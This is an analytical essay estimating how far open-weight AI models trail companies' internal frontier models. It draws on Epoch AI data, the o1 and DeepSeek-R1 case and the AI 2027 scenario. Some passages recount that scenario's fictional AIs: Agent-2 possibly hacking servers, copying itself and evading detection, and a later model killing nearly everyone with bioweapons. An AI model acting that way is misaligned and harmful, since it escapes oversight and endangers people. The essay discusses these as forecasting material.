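Take any capability level *c*, such as 150 points on the ECI. Let *O*(*c*) be the date an open-weight model first reached it, *P*(*c*) the date a public closed model first did, and *I*(*c*) the date any developer first had such a model in internal use. Then:

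- public lag = *O*(*c*) − *P*(*c*)
- release delay = *P*(*c*) − *I*(*c*)
- internal lag = *O*(*c*) − *I*(*c*) = public lag + release delay

Staff can always use their own company's product, so the release delay can't be negative and the internal lag is never shorter than the public lag.

Epoch AI estimates a public lag of four months for early 2026. A two-month release delay would make the internal lag six months, and it would take a four-month delay to make it double the public lag. A two-month delay would add 50% to Epoch AI's figure but only 25% to the eight-month lag that CAISI found for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Switching to the stricter counting rule also adds two months to Epoch AI's figure, the same amount as that delay.

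The delay in the formula is the time from when a company first reaches a capability level to when the public can first use a model at that level. It can differ from the time any one company holds a model, and competition can shorten it. Suppose Company A has a model at some level in January and holds it until June, while Company B reaches the same level in February and starts selling its model in March. The public waits two months for that level, from January to March, although A holds its model for five.

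Skipped releases can make the delay longer. Suppose A never sells its January model, finishes a better one in April and starts selling it in May, and no rival releases a model as good as the January one before then. The April model goes on sale one month after it is finished, but the public waits four months for the January level of capability. Data on the time between each product's completion and launch would not include that four-month wait, because the January model never became a product.

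The delay must also be that of the older model that open-weight developers have just matched. Kimi K2.6 was five months behind the public frontier at its release in April 2026, because Gemini 3 Pro had passed its level the previous November. If some developer first had a model that good in-house in mid-September (an invented date), Kimi K2.6 was seven months behind the internal frontier. Models that Anthropic or OpenAI were holding back in April 2026 don't affect this lag.

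The current public lag is measured at a capability level that closed companies passed months ago, while the age of the best model now being withheld applies to a much higher level. Adding the two therefore does not give the lag at either level. Anthropic's Model 2 will affect the internal lag only when an open-weight model reaches its level. The delay to add then will be the time the public had to wait for a model as good, from Anthropic or anyone else.

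### Why a new delay does not show up in the lag

A backward-looking lag is measured against levels reached months earlier, so it reflects the release habits of that time. Epoch AI's average for January to May 2026 mostly compares open-weight models with closed models from the second half of 2025. If companies began in spring 2026 to hold their models for half a year before release, neither that average nor the internal lag calculated from it would reflect the change.

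Suppose closed developers improve by 15 ECI points a year and release every model immediately until 1 January. After that they release nothing but keep improving internally at the same pace. Open-weight developers stay four months behind the internal frontier throughout.

| Date | Public lag | Internal lag | Score gap to the public closed frontier | Score gap to the internal frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
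| 1 January | 4 months | 4 months | 5 points | 5 points |
| 1 March | 4 months | 4 months | 2.5 points | 5 points |
| 30 April | 4 months | 4 months | About 0 | 5 points |

Both lags stay at four months throughout, because open-weight models are still matching models that closed companies released without delay. The difference between the two score gaps starts growing immediately, by 1.25 points a month, and equals the progress the closed companies are withholding. In May, open-weight models would overtake everything on sale and appear to have caught up, although they would be as far behind the internal frontier as in January.

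The example also shows that the formula can't be used to predict whether a longer release delay will lengthen the internal lag. If open-weight developers don't depend on closed companies' products, any increase in the delay shortens the public lag by the same amount, so the internal lag doesn't change. The internal lag grows only if withholding models also slows open-weight developers, for instance because they have no stronger model to distil from.

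In Epoch AI's table, the closed frontier rose from 136.0 points with o1-preview in September 2024 to 159.4 with GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 14.5 points a year. At that rate, withholding models for two months would put the internal frontier about 2.4 points ahead of the public one, and withholding them for six months would put it about 7 points ahead. If open-weight models stayed 8 points behind the public frontier, they would be about 10 points behind the internal frontier with a two-month delay and about 15 with a six-month delay. The six-month delay would nearly double the score gap before it affected the backward-looking lag.

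Using this as a test requires a score for an unreleased model on the same scale as the public models' scores, and companies seldom provide one. Even with one, a two-month delay would be hard to detect, because the corresponding difference of 2.4 points is much smaller than the width of Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs from 155.8 to 167.5. Comparing both models within the same resampled tables would remove some of that noise.

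Progress also comes in jumps. The public frontier gained about six points in the 12 weeks before the full o1 came out in December 2024, but only about two in the next 16 weeks. A company that held back a model for two months would have withheld far more progress in the first period than in the second.

### DeepSeek-R1 and o1

We can test the formula on one real case with enough published dates, the gap between OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. *AI 2027* uses this comparison to support its scenario's claim that the leading Chinese company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain's best models in mid-2026. In footnote 36, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors argue that "the true gap is wider than a month" because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months, and so presumably had a model about as good as R1 a few months before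 o1's launch.

The public dates alone already allow two answers. DeepSeek published R1's weights on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months after o1-preview came out but only 46 days after OpenAI added the full o1 to ChatGPT on 5 December. (Counting from the API version of 17 December gives 34 days, which is closer to the footnote's month.)

Epoch AI gives R1 139.9 points on the ECI, nearly four more than o1-preview and three fewer than o1. The public lag is therefore 4.3 months at o1-preview's level and a month and a half at R1's own level, which no public model in the table had reached before o1. The predecessor presumed in the footnote was partly public knowledge, since OpenAI had been selling an early version of o1 since September.

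Other tests rank the models differently. OpenAI's (2024) system card for the full o1 reports that it solved 13% of university-level hacking challenges, with 12 attempts at each, while o1-preview solved 25%. The company attributes the difference largely to o1-preview's better instruction-following. On that test, the December launch did not advance the public frontier, so any lag has to be measured from o1-preview's release in September.

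METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of software tasks AI agents can complete, found that DeepSeek's models from mid-2025 were about level with the frontier models of late 2024. This suggests that R1, released months earlier, had not yet caught up with o1 on long tasks done without help, though it was competitive with o1 on some other tests.

OpenAI's documents also give some internal dates. Before a launch, the company lets outside experts called red teamers search a model for dangerous behaviour. According to the system card published with o1-preview (OpenAI, 2024), red teamers had access to snapshots of the model from early August, five to six weeks before the launch. For the full o1, OpenAI says their access began in October, between five and nine weeks before the launch.

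| Level matched by R1 | First public closed model | First documented snapshots | Public lag | Internal lag, if those snapshots were already at that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview's, 136.0 points | o1-preview, 12 September 2024 | Early August 2024 | 4.3 months | About 5.5 months |
| R1's own, 139.9 points | Full o1, 5 December 2024 | October 2024 | 1.5 months | 2.7 to 3.6 months |

The condition in the last column matters because both system cards describe the snapshots as being at different stages of training, and an early one may have been weaker than the finished model. If so, the internal lag was shorter than the table suggests. But OpenAI must have had each snapshot before giving outsiders access, and the cards don't give the date when its staff started using one. If staff were already using a snapshot at the right level before the testers arrived, the internal lag was longer.

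Some evidence suggests that late snapshots of o1 were already strong. OpenAI made only small improvements, such as better instruction-following, between a near-final snapshot and the 5 December release, and it treated the snapshot's safety results as valid for the released version. METR tested a still earlier snapshot, which solved a reasoning task that no public model had solved in METR's tests. At least one ability was therefore ahead of the public frontier before the launch.

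The documents support an internal lag of roughly three to five and a half months, and a release delay of one to two months for models of o1's class. The footnote's reasoning gives a similar lag. If "a few months" before o1's launch means two to four, R1 trailed OpenAI's internal models by three and a half to five and a half months. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors were right that one month was too short, but most of the correction at o1-preview's level comes from choosing the right public model, and unreleased work adds only about a month.

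A much longer lag is possible, but little evidence supports it. Fortune (2024) traces OpenAI's published work on mathematical reasoning to a May 2023 paper. In November 2023, rumours spread about Q*, an experimental OpenAI model that had reportedly shown promising results in mathematics. Leaked information later identified it as an early stage of o1. If Q* was already as good as R1 at that point, the internal lag would have been about 14 months.

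But promising results in mathematics fall well short of R1's general ability, and a research project normally starts well before it produces a good model. The footnote's "many months" of work on o1 likewise doesn't establish when OpenAI had a model as capable as R1, because it only indicates when the work started. Five and a half months is a reasonable upper estimate from the documents, though OpenAI may have had such a model earlier.

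### The delay on the open-weight side

R1 also existed inside DeepSeek before its weights came out on 20 January 2025. The public lag and the internal lag both run until that release, so both already include whatever time DeepSeek spent testing R1 and preparing to release it.

The developer lag excludes the time a developer uses a model before publishing it. If, for illustration, DeepSeek had used R1 for a month before publishing it, the internal lag of three to five and a half months would become a developer lag of two to four and a half months.

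Footnote 36 of *AI 2027* supports a claim about how far DeepCent's research trails OpenBrain's, so it needs to correct for release delay at both the leading and the trailing developer. *AI 2027* corrects only for OpenAI's delay, which biases the comparison towards a longer lag.

If both companies held their models for the same length of time before release, the two corrections cancel out, and the time between the public releases equals the developer lag. OpenAI's documented delay of one to two months is short enough that the two delays could have been nearly equal. In that case, the public dates already gave a good estimate of the developer lag without the footnote's corrections, as long as the comparison used the right OpenAI model.

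### How much progress a month contains

Adding months of delay to months of lag makes sense only if each month represents a similar amount of progress, which has not been true even recently. In Epoch AI's table, the public frontier gained 10 points in the 18 months from GPT-4 (March 2023) to o1-preview, then more than 23 in the 19 months from o1-preview to GPT-5.5 Pro. A four-month delay equals about 2.2 points at the first rate and 4.8 at the second. These rates depend on where one divides the period, and a point near the top of the scale may not represent the same improvement as one near the bottom.

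*AI 2027* expects a stronger version of the same effect, because its AI systems take over more and more of the research. It measures this with the AI R&D progress multiplier, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI help. Algorithmic progress means finding better ways to turn computing power into capability. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes a week and a half's worth of this progress in one week, including the time its experiments take to run. The scenario attributes about half of all progress to algorithms and the rest to using more computing power, and the multiplier does not apply to the second half.

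If half of progress runs *m* times faster and the other half continues as before, a simple average gives the overall speed:

overall speed = ½ + ½*m*

For a multiplier of four, the simple average is 2.5. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors put it at "roughly 2x". Four withheld months would contain about eight months of progress at the earlier pace by their figure, or ten by the simple average. At 14.5 ECI points a year, that is a gap of 10 to 12 points, compared with about five for four months at the earlier pace.

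These numbers are illustrative. The fourfold multiplier belongs to a fictional model in March 2027, and the scenario presents it as an uncertain best guess. With the scenario's multiplier of 1.5 for early 2026, four months would bring only five months of progress at the earlier pace, and no current estimate of the lag is precise enough to detect a one-month difference.

The conversion also depends heavily on the share of progress that comes from algorithms. If that share were a quarter instead of half, a fourfold speedup in algorithmic progress would raise the overall pace to 1.75 times the original, and four months would bring seven months of progress at the original pace. If the share were three quarters, four months would bring 13 months of progress.

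The formula also doesn't work for very large multipliers. *AI 2027* gives the example of a hundredfold multiplier in a field where the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 has been halving every year. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before research ran into diminishing returns and physical limits. For four months at that speed, the formula gives about 17 years of earlier progress, but in the scenario's example the algorithmic gains run out within about five weeks.

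Faster research at the leading company would also take a long time to appear in the lag. Suppose open-weight models are four months behind the internal frontier. The leader then doubles its pace for four months, while open-weight developers continue at the old pace. They need eight months to cover the ground that the leader covered in four, so the internal lag rises from four months to eight, but only a year after the speed-up began. Throughout that year, the backward-looking lag would understate how long open-weight models will take to match what the leader already has.

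Open-weight developers would probably speed up too, because they can also use AI in their research. But they can only use their own models and publicly available ones, so the longer the leader delays releasing its best model, the greater its advantage in research speed.

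## How AI 2027 uses the gap

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses each new model to build the next one faster, and from 2027 it keeps the best of them to itself. Open-weight models have almost no part in the story. Readers can still infer from it that such models hardly matter, because nobody outside the company can use the models that determine what happens. That argument combines several claims, only some of which are in the scenario.

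### What OpenBrain releases, and when

In late 2025, OpenBrain's latest public model is Agent-0. The company has just finished training Agent-1 and uses it internally, and its competitors are three to nine months behind. In early 2026, several competing public models match or beat Agent-0, and one of them is open-weight. OpenBrain responds by releasing Agent-1. In late 2026, when others again seem to be catching up, it releases Agent-1-mini, which costs a tenth as much as Agent-1.

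The pattern changes in January 2027, when OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2. The model can triple OpenBrain's pace of algorithmic progress, while the latest version of Agent-1 could double it. The official reason for withholding Agent-2 is the safety team's finding that it might be able to hack into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection, but the company also wants to concentrate on its own research. Officially, only about 200 OpenBrain researchers and 50 government officials know what Agent-2 can do, but Chinese spies also know, and they steal its weights in February.

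Agent-3 follows in March, and OpenBrain plans to keep it in-house for the foreseeable future. By May it has released neither model. In July, trailing American companies release models that approach OpenBrain's automated coder from January. OpenBrain then announces that it has achieved AGI (artificial general intelligence) and releases Agent-3-mini, a distilled model that is weaker than Agent-3 and ten times cheaper. OpenBrain has Agent-4 by September, but the public learns of it only in October, when a whistleblower leaks a memo to the New York Times.

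*AI 2027* then splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027. Senior politicians and military leaders get restricted access in December, and the public gets the model by mid-2028. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a more transparent series of models. The fourth, Safer-4, arrives in April 2028, and the public gets a smaller version in May.

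| Date in the scenario | Best model inside OpenBrain | Best named OpenBrain model open to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 | Agent-0 |
| Early 2026 | Improved versions of Agent-1 | Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Agent-1 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-1 |
| July 2027 | Agent-3 | Agent-3-mini |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | Agent-3-mini |
| November 2027, race ending | Agent-5 | Agent-3-mini |
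| Mid-2028, race ending | Agent-5 | Agent-5 |
| May 2028, slowdown ending | Safer-4 | A smaller Safer-4 |

The table probably makes the public's wait look longer than Kokotajlo and Lifland intend. They write in footnote 28 that they expect OpenBrain to release models more often than every eight months, but that they leave the incremental releases out of the story for brevity.

Release delays in AI 2027 are uneven. The public waits a few months for Agent-1 and about six months for a model near Agent-2's level. A model that clearly surpasses the full Agent-3 may take more than a year to reach the public, but the small version of Safer-4 comes out about a month after the original. The amount of progress made in each month of delay grows much faster than the delays do. By June 2027, OpenBrain's overall progress runs at about five times the normal rate, so holding a model back for one month hides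 about five months of ordinary progress.

### Two reasons for the gap

Two of the scenario's footnotes explain why the public is behind, and they support gaps of very different sizes.

In footnote 46, which is about Agent-2, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that a few months often pass between internal results and a model's release, partly because the company uses some of that time for red teaming. They add that OpenBrain is still getting large returns from further training, so it has little reason to turn Agent-2 into a product yet. These reasons for delay don't require secrecy or a change of strategy. A company that worked this way would always be a few months ahead of its customers, and there would be no reason for the delay to grow.

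Footnote 31 describes a gap that grows. In the early 2026 part of the story, OpenBrain's executives begin to worry that China could steal Agent-1. Safety researchers have long warned that a company could use AI to speed up its research in private until nobody could keep track of it. OpenBrain uses this warning to justify secrecy, citing its models' dangerous research ability as a reason not to inform the public. The footnote calls this "the beginning of a gap between the company's internal and public capabilities". Because the models are best at AI research, the public's understanding of the frontier keeps falling further behind.

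The public's understanding of models can lag less than its access to them. The public learns that Agent-4 exists about a month after OpenBrain has it, through the leak, but cannot use anything as good until 2028. Foreign governments are even less informed. OpenBrain had promised to share models with Britain's AISI before deployment, but it counted only external deployment, so in May 2027 the British know nothing about the new models.

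### What the scenario states about open-weight models

AI 2027 mentions an "open-weights model" once, in the early 2026 passage. It uses the words "open source" once, in the slowdown ending, where activists talk about open source during the backlash against OpenBrain. The race ending doesn't mention open models.

AI 2027 says only one thing about the capability of open-weight models, which is that one of them matches or exceeds Agent-0 by early 2026. The scenario does not give a lag in months, but footnote 28 allows a rough estimate. If its eight months are the time between the releases of Agent-0 and Agent-1, the open-weight model trails Agent-0 by up to eight months. That is within the range of real-world estimates for 2026. The model is also a full generation behind the internal frontier, since OpenBrain has been using Agent-1 since late 2025.

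For the period after early 2026, readers have to infer the position of open-weight models from passages about other things. The lag of three to nine months is for rival companies, whose models may be closed. DeepCent's six-month lag is also between developers, and DeepCent never publishes any weights in the story. According to footnote 16, DeepCent is a stand-in for several Chinese companies, but readers who think of it as the real DeepSeek may assume that it publishes weights. A footnote to the slowdown ending mentions that consumers do not have the most powerful models, but this is about the public frontier.

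These passages allow an estimate of the open-weight lag in 2027. Rivals' public models approach Agent-2's January level in July. If open-weight models trail public models by four to eight months, as they do on several current estimates, they approach that level between November 2027 and March 2028, 10 to 14 months after OpenBrain's internal models. In the race ending, OpenBrain is already using Agent-5 by November.

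The scenario also removes most of the developers that might publish strong weights. From mid-2026, China nationalises its AI research and gradually merges its best researchers into a collective led by DeepCent. Footnote 16 names DeepSeek and Alibaba, which both publish weights in reality, among China's strong projects. In the slowdown ending, the American government effectively shuts down the AGI projects of the five US companies closest behind the leader in November 2027. In 2028 the United States and China begin replacing their chips with ones that run only AI systems approved under a treaty, which would leave fewer and fewer machines able to run a downloaded model. These events could explain why open-weight models vanish from the story, but AI 2027 does not offer them as the explanation.

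Scott Alexander, one of the co-authors, comes much closer to stating the argument in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He concludes that open models can't be an effective check on superintelligences after an intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems rapidly improve AI. He also expects that once models become good at cyberwarfare, companies like Meta and DeepSeek will face pressure to hold back releases until they are sure nobody can misuse the models for hacking. If that proves difficult, he expects open-weight models to fall even further behind. Z.ai's delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights is an early case. Alexander's conclusion doesn't imply that open models are unimportant, since a model too weak to restrain a superintelligence could still do a great deal of harm.

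### The argument in premises

Put together from these passages, the argument runs as follows:

1. Open-weight models trail the best public models by months.
2. Leading companies have better models that they do not release.
3. They withhold more as AI takes over more of their research.
4. The internal lag is therefore much longer than the public lag.
5. The most capable internal models decide how events turn out.
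6. Open-weight models therefore have little effect on the outcome.

**Open-weight models trail public ones by months.** The measured lags are good evidence of this for 2026. The argument holds in 2027 and beyond only if open-weight developers don't find a way to catch up. A cheap new training method that anyone could copy would shrink the lag quickly. This happened on a small scale with reasoning models, when DeepSeek-R1 followed o1-preview within months. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering. The argument can hold even if open-weight developers don't slow down, as long as the leader speeds up.

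**Companies withhold better models.** For this to be true, unreleased models must be clearly better than those on sale in the fields that matter, and people inside the company must be using them. People at Anthropic do use Model 2, but its small general lead over Mythos 5 is closer to the ordinary delay of a few months in footnote 46 than to the gap in September 2027, when OpenBrain has Agent-4 and the public has Agent-3-mini.

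**Withholding grows with automation.** This requires AI to speed up research a great deal and companies to respond by releasing less, and either could happen without the other. Experts disagree about the speed-up. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, reports that some observers see the use of AI in leading companies' research as a sign that full automation is coming, possibly with a rapid acceleration in capabilities, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing tools.

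Kokotajlo and Lifland, who helped write AI 2027, have also changed their forecasts. In the story, OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, a system that does any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. AI Futures Project, which publishes the two men's forecasts, now tracks a similar milestone called the Automated Coder. An AI company reaches it when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In early 2026, Kokotajlo moved his median date for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount. Kokotajlo's date is still more than a year later than the story's, so the period when companies withhold the most would presumably come later too.

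Even if research does speed up, companies may not withhold more. In the scenario, OpenBrain releases Agent-1 and Agent-3-mini in response to competitors' products. It can delay Agent-2 for so long because no rival offers anything close to it for six months. If a rival had been one month behind, OpenBrain might have released Agent-2 in February.

**The internal lag is much longer than the public lag.** This requires a release delay that is long compared with the public lag, and the delay of roughly six months for Agent-2's level would be enough. But a longer delay alone may only shorten the public lag, without lengthening the internal one. Open-weight models fall further behind the internal frontier only if the leader speeds up or they slow down. In AI 2027, automated research speeds up the leader, and secrecy matters mainly because it keeps others from using the same models to speed up too.

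**The internal frontier decides the outcome.** AI 2027 illustrates this claim with a story but gives little argument for it. In August 2027, American defence officials wonder whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent "blind and defenseless" against cyberattacks. Control of the best system then decides nearly everything in both endings. Open-weight models would be unimportant in such a scenario only if the decisive events happened quickly and weaker models could not cause anything decisive first. Their importance also depends on which outcome is meant. A model released for download a year after it was built will probably not determine who builds the first superintelligence, but it could still help someone cause an epidemic.

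### Dickson's objection and Kokotajlo's replies

The AI researcher Andrew Dickson raised this problem soon after *AI 2027* came out. He admires the scenario but finds it untenable to leave open models out of a story about the next few years. He makes the same complaint about *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, which does not mention them, and about Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which treats them as a side issue that will soon be irrelevant. Dickson does not insist that open models be the main storyline, and he would accept a scenario in which they disappear, for instance through global regulation, if it explained how that could happen so fast.

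He is slightly unfair to *AI 2027* on the facts, because he overlooks its open-weight model that matches Agent-0. But *AI 2027* gives that model only one sentence, in early 2026, which hardly answers his objection. His objection rests on three dangers. First, nobody can withdraw an open model or enforce safeguards on it, so its risks are harder to reduce even when it lags. Second, many more people can use it, including governments such as North Korea's, which could not train a frontier model but has hackers and weapons to combine with an open one. Third, a slowdown at the leading companies might increase the danger, because the world would wait longer for a superintelligence able to police everyone else.

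Kokotajlo replied in the comments that he expects no engineered super-viruses between 2025 and 2027, because open-weight models won't be good enough to make one on their own and few groups want to. He would be much more concerned if Dickson could show him, say, ten groups that wanted such a virus and lacked only the knowledge that a language model could supply. He dismissed Dickson's worry about drone assassinations because a person can already fly the drone and a large language model adds little.

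For the later years, Dickson assumed that open models lag by one year, based on an older estimate by Epoch AI. By February 2028 in the slowdown ending, Safer-3 can describe how to make a mirror-life organism, a synthetic organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. With a one-year lag, anyone could download a model with that ability by February 2029. Dickson raised the same problem with rogue AI. OpenBrain's staff fear losing control of their models in 2027, and he asked why the scenario doesn't mention open models with the same abilities a year later, when they would be available to people who might remove every safeguard.

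Kokotajlo answered that a year is already a long time in AI, and that during an intelligence explosion it is long enough to make a model irrelevant. He thought a minor company might release an open-weight equivalent of the February 2027 model in 2028, though this was not guaranteed. By then, he expected, vast numbers of superintelligences would be working in the economy and the military. They would probably discover a terrorist group before it could finish a weapon, and if mirror life did get out, they would know how to stop it or limit the damage. He thought that in the race ending they would attack any terrorists or rival companies that posed a real threat, though probably none would pose one. AI 2027 left this out because space was limited and it did not seem worth including. Kokotajlo said more than once that he was not confident, and he encouraged Dickson to write his own scenario.

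Dickson asked for surveys or formal arguments showing that a one-year lag would make open models irrelevant. Kokotajlo pointed to the scenario's research on takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from matching human researchers to far surpassing them. He said he knew of no survey and wouldn't have trusted one, because hardly anyone had thought seriously about the question.

### Falling behind while becoming more dangerous

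Kokotajlo and Dickson are partly arguing about different quantities. Kokotajlo argues for the irrelevance of open-weight models by comparing them with the best models of the same date. Dickson is concerned with what they can do regardless of what else exists. Open-weight models can fall further behind the frontier and still become good enough for new tasks, such as guiding an amateur through making a pathogen.

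Suppose open-weight models gain 15 points a year on some capability scale, the leader is 8 points ahead of them, and a dangerous ability appears 20 points above their current level. The table compares a leader that improves at the same pace as open-weight models with one that improves five times as fast, as OpenBrain does in June 2027.

| | Leader gains 15 points a year | Leader gains 75 points a year |
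|---|---|---|
| Leader reaches the dangerous level | After 9.6 months | After 1.9 months |
| Open-weight models reach it | After 16 months | After 16 months |
| Time between the two | 6.4 months | 14.1 months |
| Score gap when open-weight models reach it | 8 points | 88 points |

With the faster leader, the open-weight models look eleven times further behind, but they become dangerous on the same day either way. So a large lag alone does not show that open-weight models are unimportant.

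The table also contains the best reason to take Kokotajlo's reply seriously. With the faster leader, defenders have about 14 months to prepare instead of six, and their best model is far stronger than the one an attacker can download. A large relative lag is useful if someone uses the lead in time to put protections in place, such as patching software, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling vaccines.

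Withholding a model makes it harder for hospitals, software firms, foreign governments and others to protect themselves. In the scenario's 2027, few of them can use anything like Agent-3. The American government gives its closest intelligence allies limited access in August, and in October other allies are outraged to find that they have seen only obsolete models. An internal model protects outsiders only if its owner uses it on their behalf. A company could do this by finding flaws and sending out the fixes, but the scenario doesn't show OpenBrain doing so.

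The tests in the scenario show the thresholds are close. In January 2027, Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself without human help. Shortly before Agent-3-mini's release in July, an outside evaluator retrains it on public data about biological weapons, after which it appears alarmingly good at instructing amateurs. The government believes terrorists with its weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. Agent-3-mini resists attempts to get round its safeguards, which contains the risk as long as it runs on OpenBrain's servers, but an open-weight equivalent would have no such protection.

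With Dickson's one-year lag, open-weight models reach the level of Agent-2 in January 2028 and Agent-3-mini in July 2028. In the race ending, Agent-5 has been advising the American government since December 2027. In the slowdown ending, Safer-4 is superintelligent by April 2028. On these dates, Kokotajlo's defenders exist by the time an open-weight Agent-3-mini would, although an open-weight Agent-2 could arrive a few months before Safer-4. In the race ending, however, open-weight models are unimportant mainly because something worse happens. Agent-5's successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

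Kokotajlo's reply about superintelligent defenders depends on takeoff speed, which AI 2027 describes as very uncertain. In its scenario, AI goes from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything during 2027, but by its estimate this could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower. At the slow end, the year becomes five years. If open-weight models were still one year behind, anyone could download an equivalent of Agent-2 for about four years before superintelligence existed. During those years there would be no superintelligent defenders, and the world would depend on ordinary safeguards and on Kokotajlo being right that few groups want to build such weapons.

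That judgement doesn't depend on the lag. If very few people want to cause a mass-casualty epidemic, open-weight models are safer whatever the lag, even if there is none. If ten groups want to cause one, a lag only delays them. The claim that open-weight models are unimportant therefore also assumes that the leader's advantage reaches defenders before the dangerous ability reaches attackers, and that nothing irreversible happens first. Both assumptions are reasonable at the scenario's pace, but the second is doubtful if takeoff is several times slower.

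GLM-5.3 has already crossed a threshold of this kind in cybersecurity by producing working attacks on Firefox, although it trailed the closed frontier by months.

### How the predictions have held up

The AI 2027 team has graded its predictions for 2025, but the grades are little evidence about the gap between internal and public models. Two of the graded predictions were that AI companies' revenues would triple over 2025 and that OpenBrain's valuation would reach $1 trillion. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of the graders explains that a widely quoted score of 80% is the average of the results for revenue and valuation. Valuation had been growing at 44% of the predicted speed, so if the average is a simple one, revenue was at about 116%. The grader adds that valuation has since roughly returned to the predicted trend.

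Strong revenue shows that companies sell models people want, but not what unreleased models they have. The scenario's long release delays don't begin until January 2027, so results from 2025 can't test them.

One objection to the scenario is that consumers get the best coding models after about a month. If that is true of coding models in general, footnote 46's "few months" is too long for the products that matter most to AI research. With a one-month delay, the internal frontier would be only a little over one ECI point ahead of the public frontier, and the internal lag would be barely longer than the public lag.

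This is a good objection to any claim that a large gap already exists. It is weaker against the forecast, because OpenBrain, too, releases Agent-1 within months and starts withholding models only when they speed up research much more than Agent-1 does. The objection also covers only models that reach consumers, which leaves out Model 2.

AI 2027 includes benchmark predictions that could be used to check its account of open-weight models. Footnote 29 predicts that Agent-1, OpenBrain's model of early 2026, would score 80% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks; 85% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark; and 1.3 on RE-Bench, which would match top human experts given eight hours on well-defined AI research problems. An open-weight model that reached all three scores would have caught up with Agent-1, at least on these tests. The time between Agent-1's fictional date and the date the open-weight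 model reached those scores would be the lag at that one level of capability.

### A scenario without the runaway leader

Kokotajlo's team has since published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what they think should happen. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary, the United States and China make a verifiable deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Governments and companies use the cautious decade before that to solve alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), spread the technology's power widely and keep the changes reversible.

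Such a deal would prevent the runaway speed-up that makes the internal frontier pull away in *AI 2027*. A lag of several months would then represent only several months of ordinary progress, and secret models would give their owners a smaller advantage. Open-weight models would also have more than a decade to cross dangerous thresholds before any superintelligence could help contain them. Dickson's worry about slowdowns therefore applies more strongly to Plan A than to the scenario he criticised, and such a plan needs rules for downloadable models that *AI 2027* could leave out.

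## How long companies have held models before release

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain holds its early models for a few months and its later ones for half a year or longer. Real companies have done both. The evidence for any one case is usually limited, because AI companies seldom publish when their staff start using a model.

The table measures each delay from the earliest date for which a document or news report shows that the developer had the model. The model must have existed before that date, so most of the delays are minimums. A dash marks a step without a documented date.

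| Model | Earliest dated evidence | Restricted release | Public release | Delay | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | About September 2022 | – | 14 March 2023 | About 6 months | Good: OpenAI's own system card |
| o3 | 20 December 2024 | – | 16 April 2025 | 117 days | Good on dates, but the version on sale may have differed |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | July 2025 | – | – | Open | Weak: a commentary that expected a wait of months |
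| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | March 2026, to early-access customers | 9 June 2026, as Claude Fable 5 | 10 to 14 weeks, longer in cybersecurity | Good on dates |
| Google's AI co-mathematician | 8 May 2026 | – | – | Open | Weak: one row in a database |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | 15 July 2026 | – | None planned | Open | Good: Anthropic's own risk report |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | Planned for the days after 3 September | At least 27 days | Good as a minimum |
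| OpenAI's mathematics model | 1 September 2026 | – | – | Open: at least 55 days, possibly 89 or more | Good on the start, weaker on how long it lasted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September 2026 | – | Cancelled; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November 2026 | About 7 weeks to its successor | Fair: a press report and a statement by OpenAI |

### Waits that ended

Among models that have since been released to the public, GPT-4 was held the longest. OpenAI had it internally for six months before the public release, according to the company's system card, which Pistillo cites. No rival sold a comparable model during that time, so the public also waited six months for that level of capability. But the case is more than three years old, and OpenAI now releases new models far more often.

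OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it 117 days later. The released version is dated April, so it may not be the model that OpenAI had in December. No other public model in Epoch AI's table seems to have reached o3's ECI score of 147.3 before o3 did. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest, with 145.1 on 25 March 2025. If the December version of o3 was no better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public waited at most 95 days for a model at least as good.

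The first open-weight model to score above o3 seems to have been Kimi K2.5, on 27 January 2026. That makes the public lag 286 days, or 9.4 months, and the internal lag at least 403 days, or about 13 months. Both lags would be shorter if near misses counted, because the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 had scored within a point of o3 eight weeks earlier. In either case, the release delay makes the internal lag close to four months longer than the public lag.

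METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, the same month a data leak revealed the model. Anthropic let only selected organisations use it. On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. The public therefore waited 10 to 14 weeks for general access, depending on when in March the count starts. The wait continued after 9 June for cybersecurity, because Fable 5 passes that work to an older model.

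The public may have got some of Mythos Preview's capabilities sooner from a rival model. OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5 on 23 April, and that model also produced one of the large jumps in cyber capability that AISI recorded. In any field where GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview, the public waited only three to eight weeks for that level of capability.

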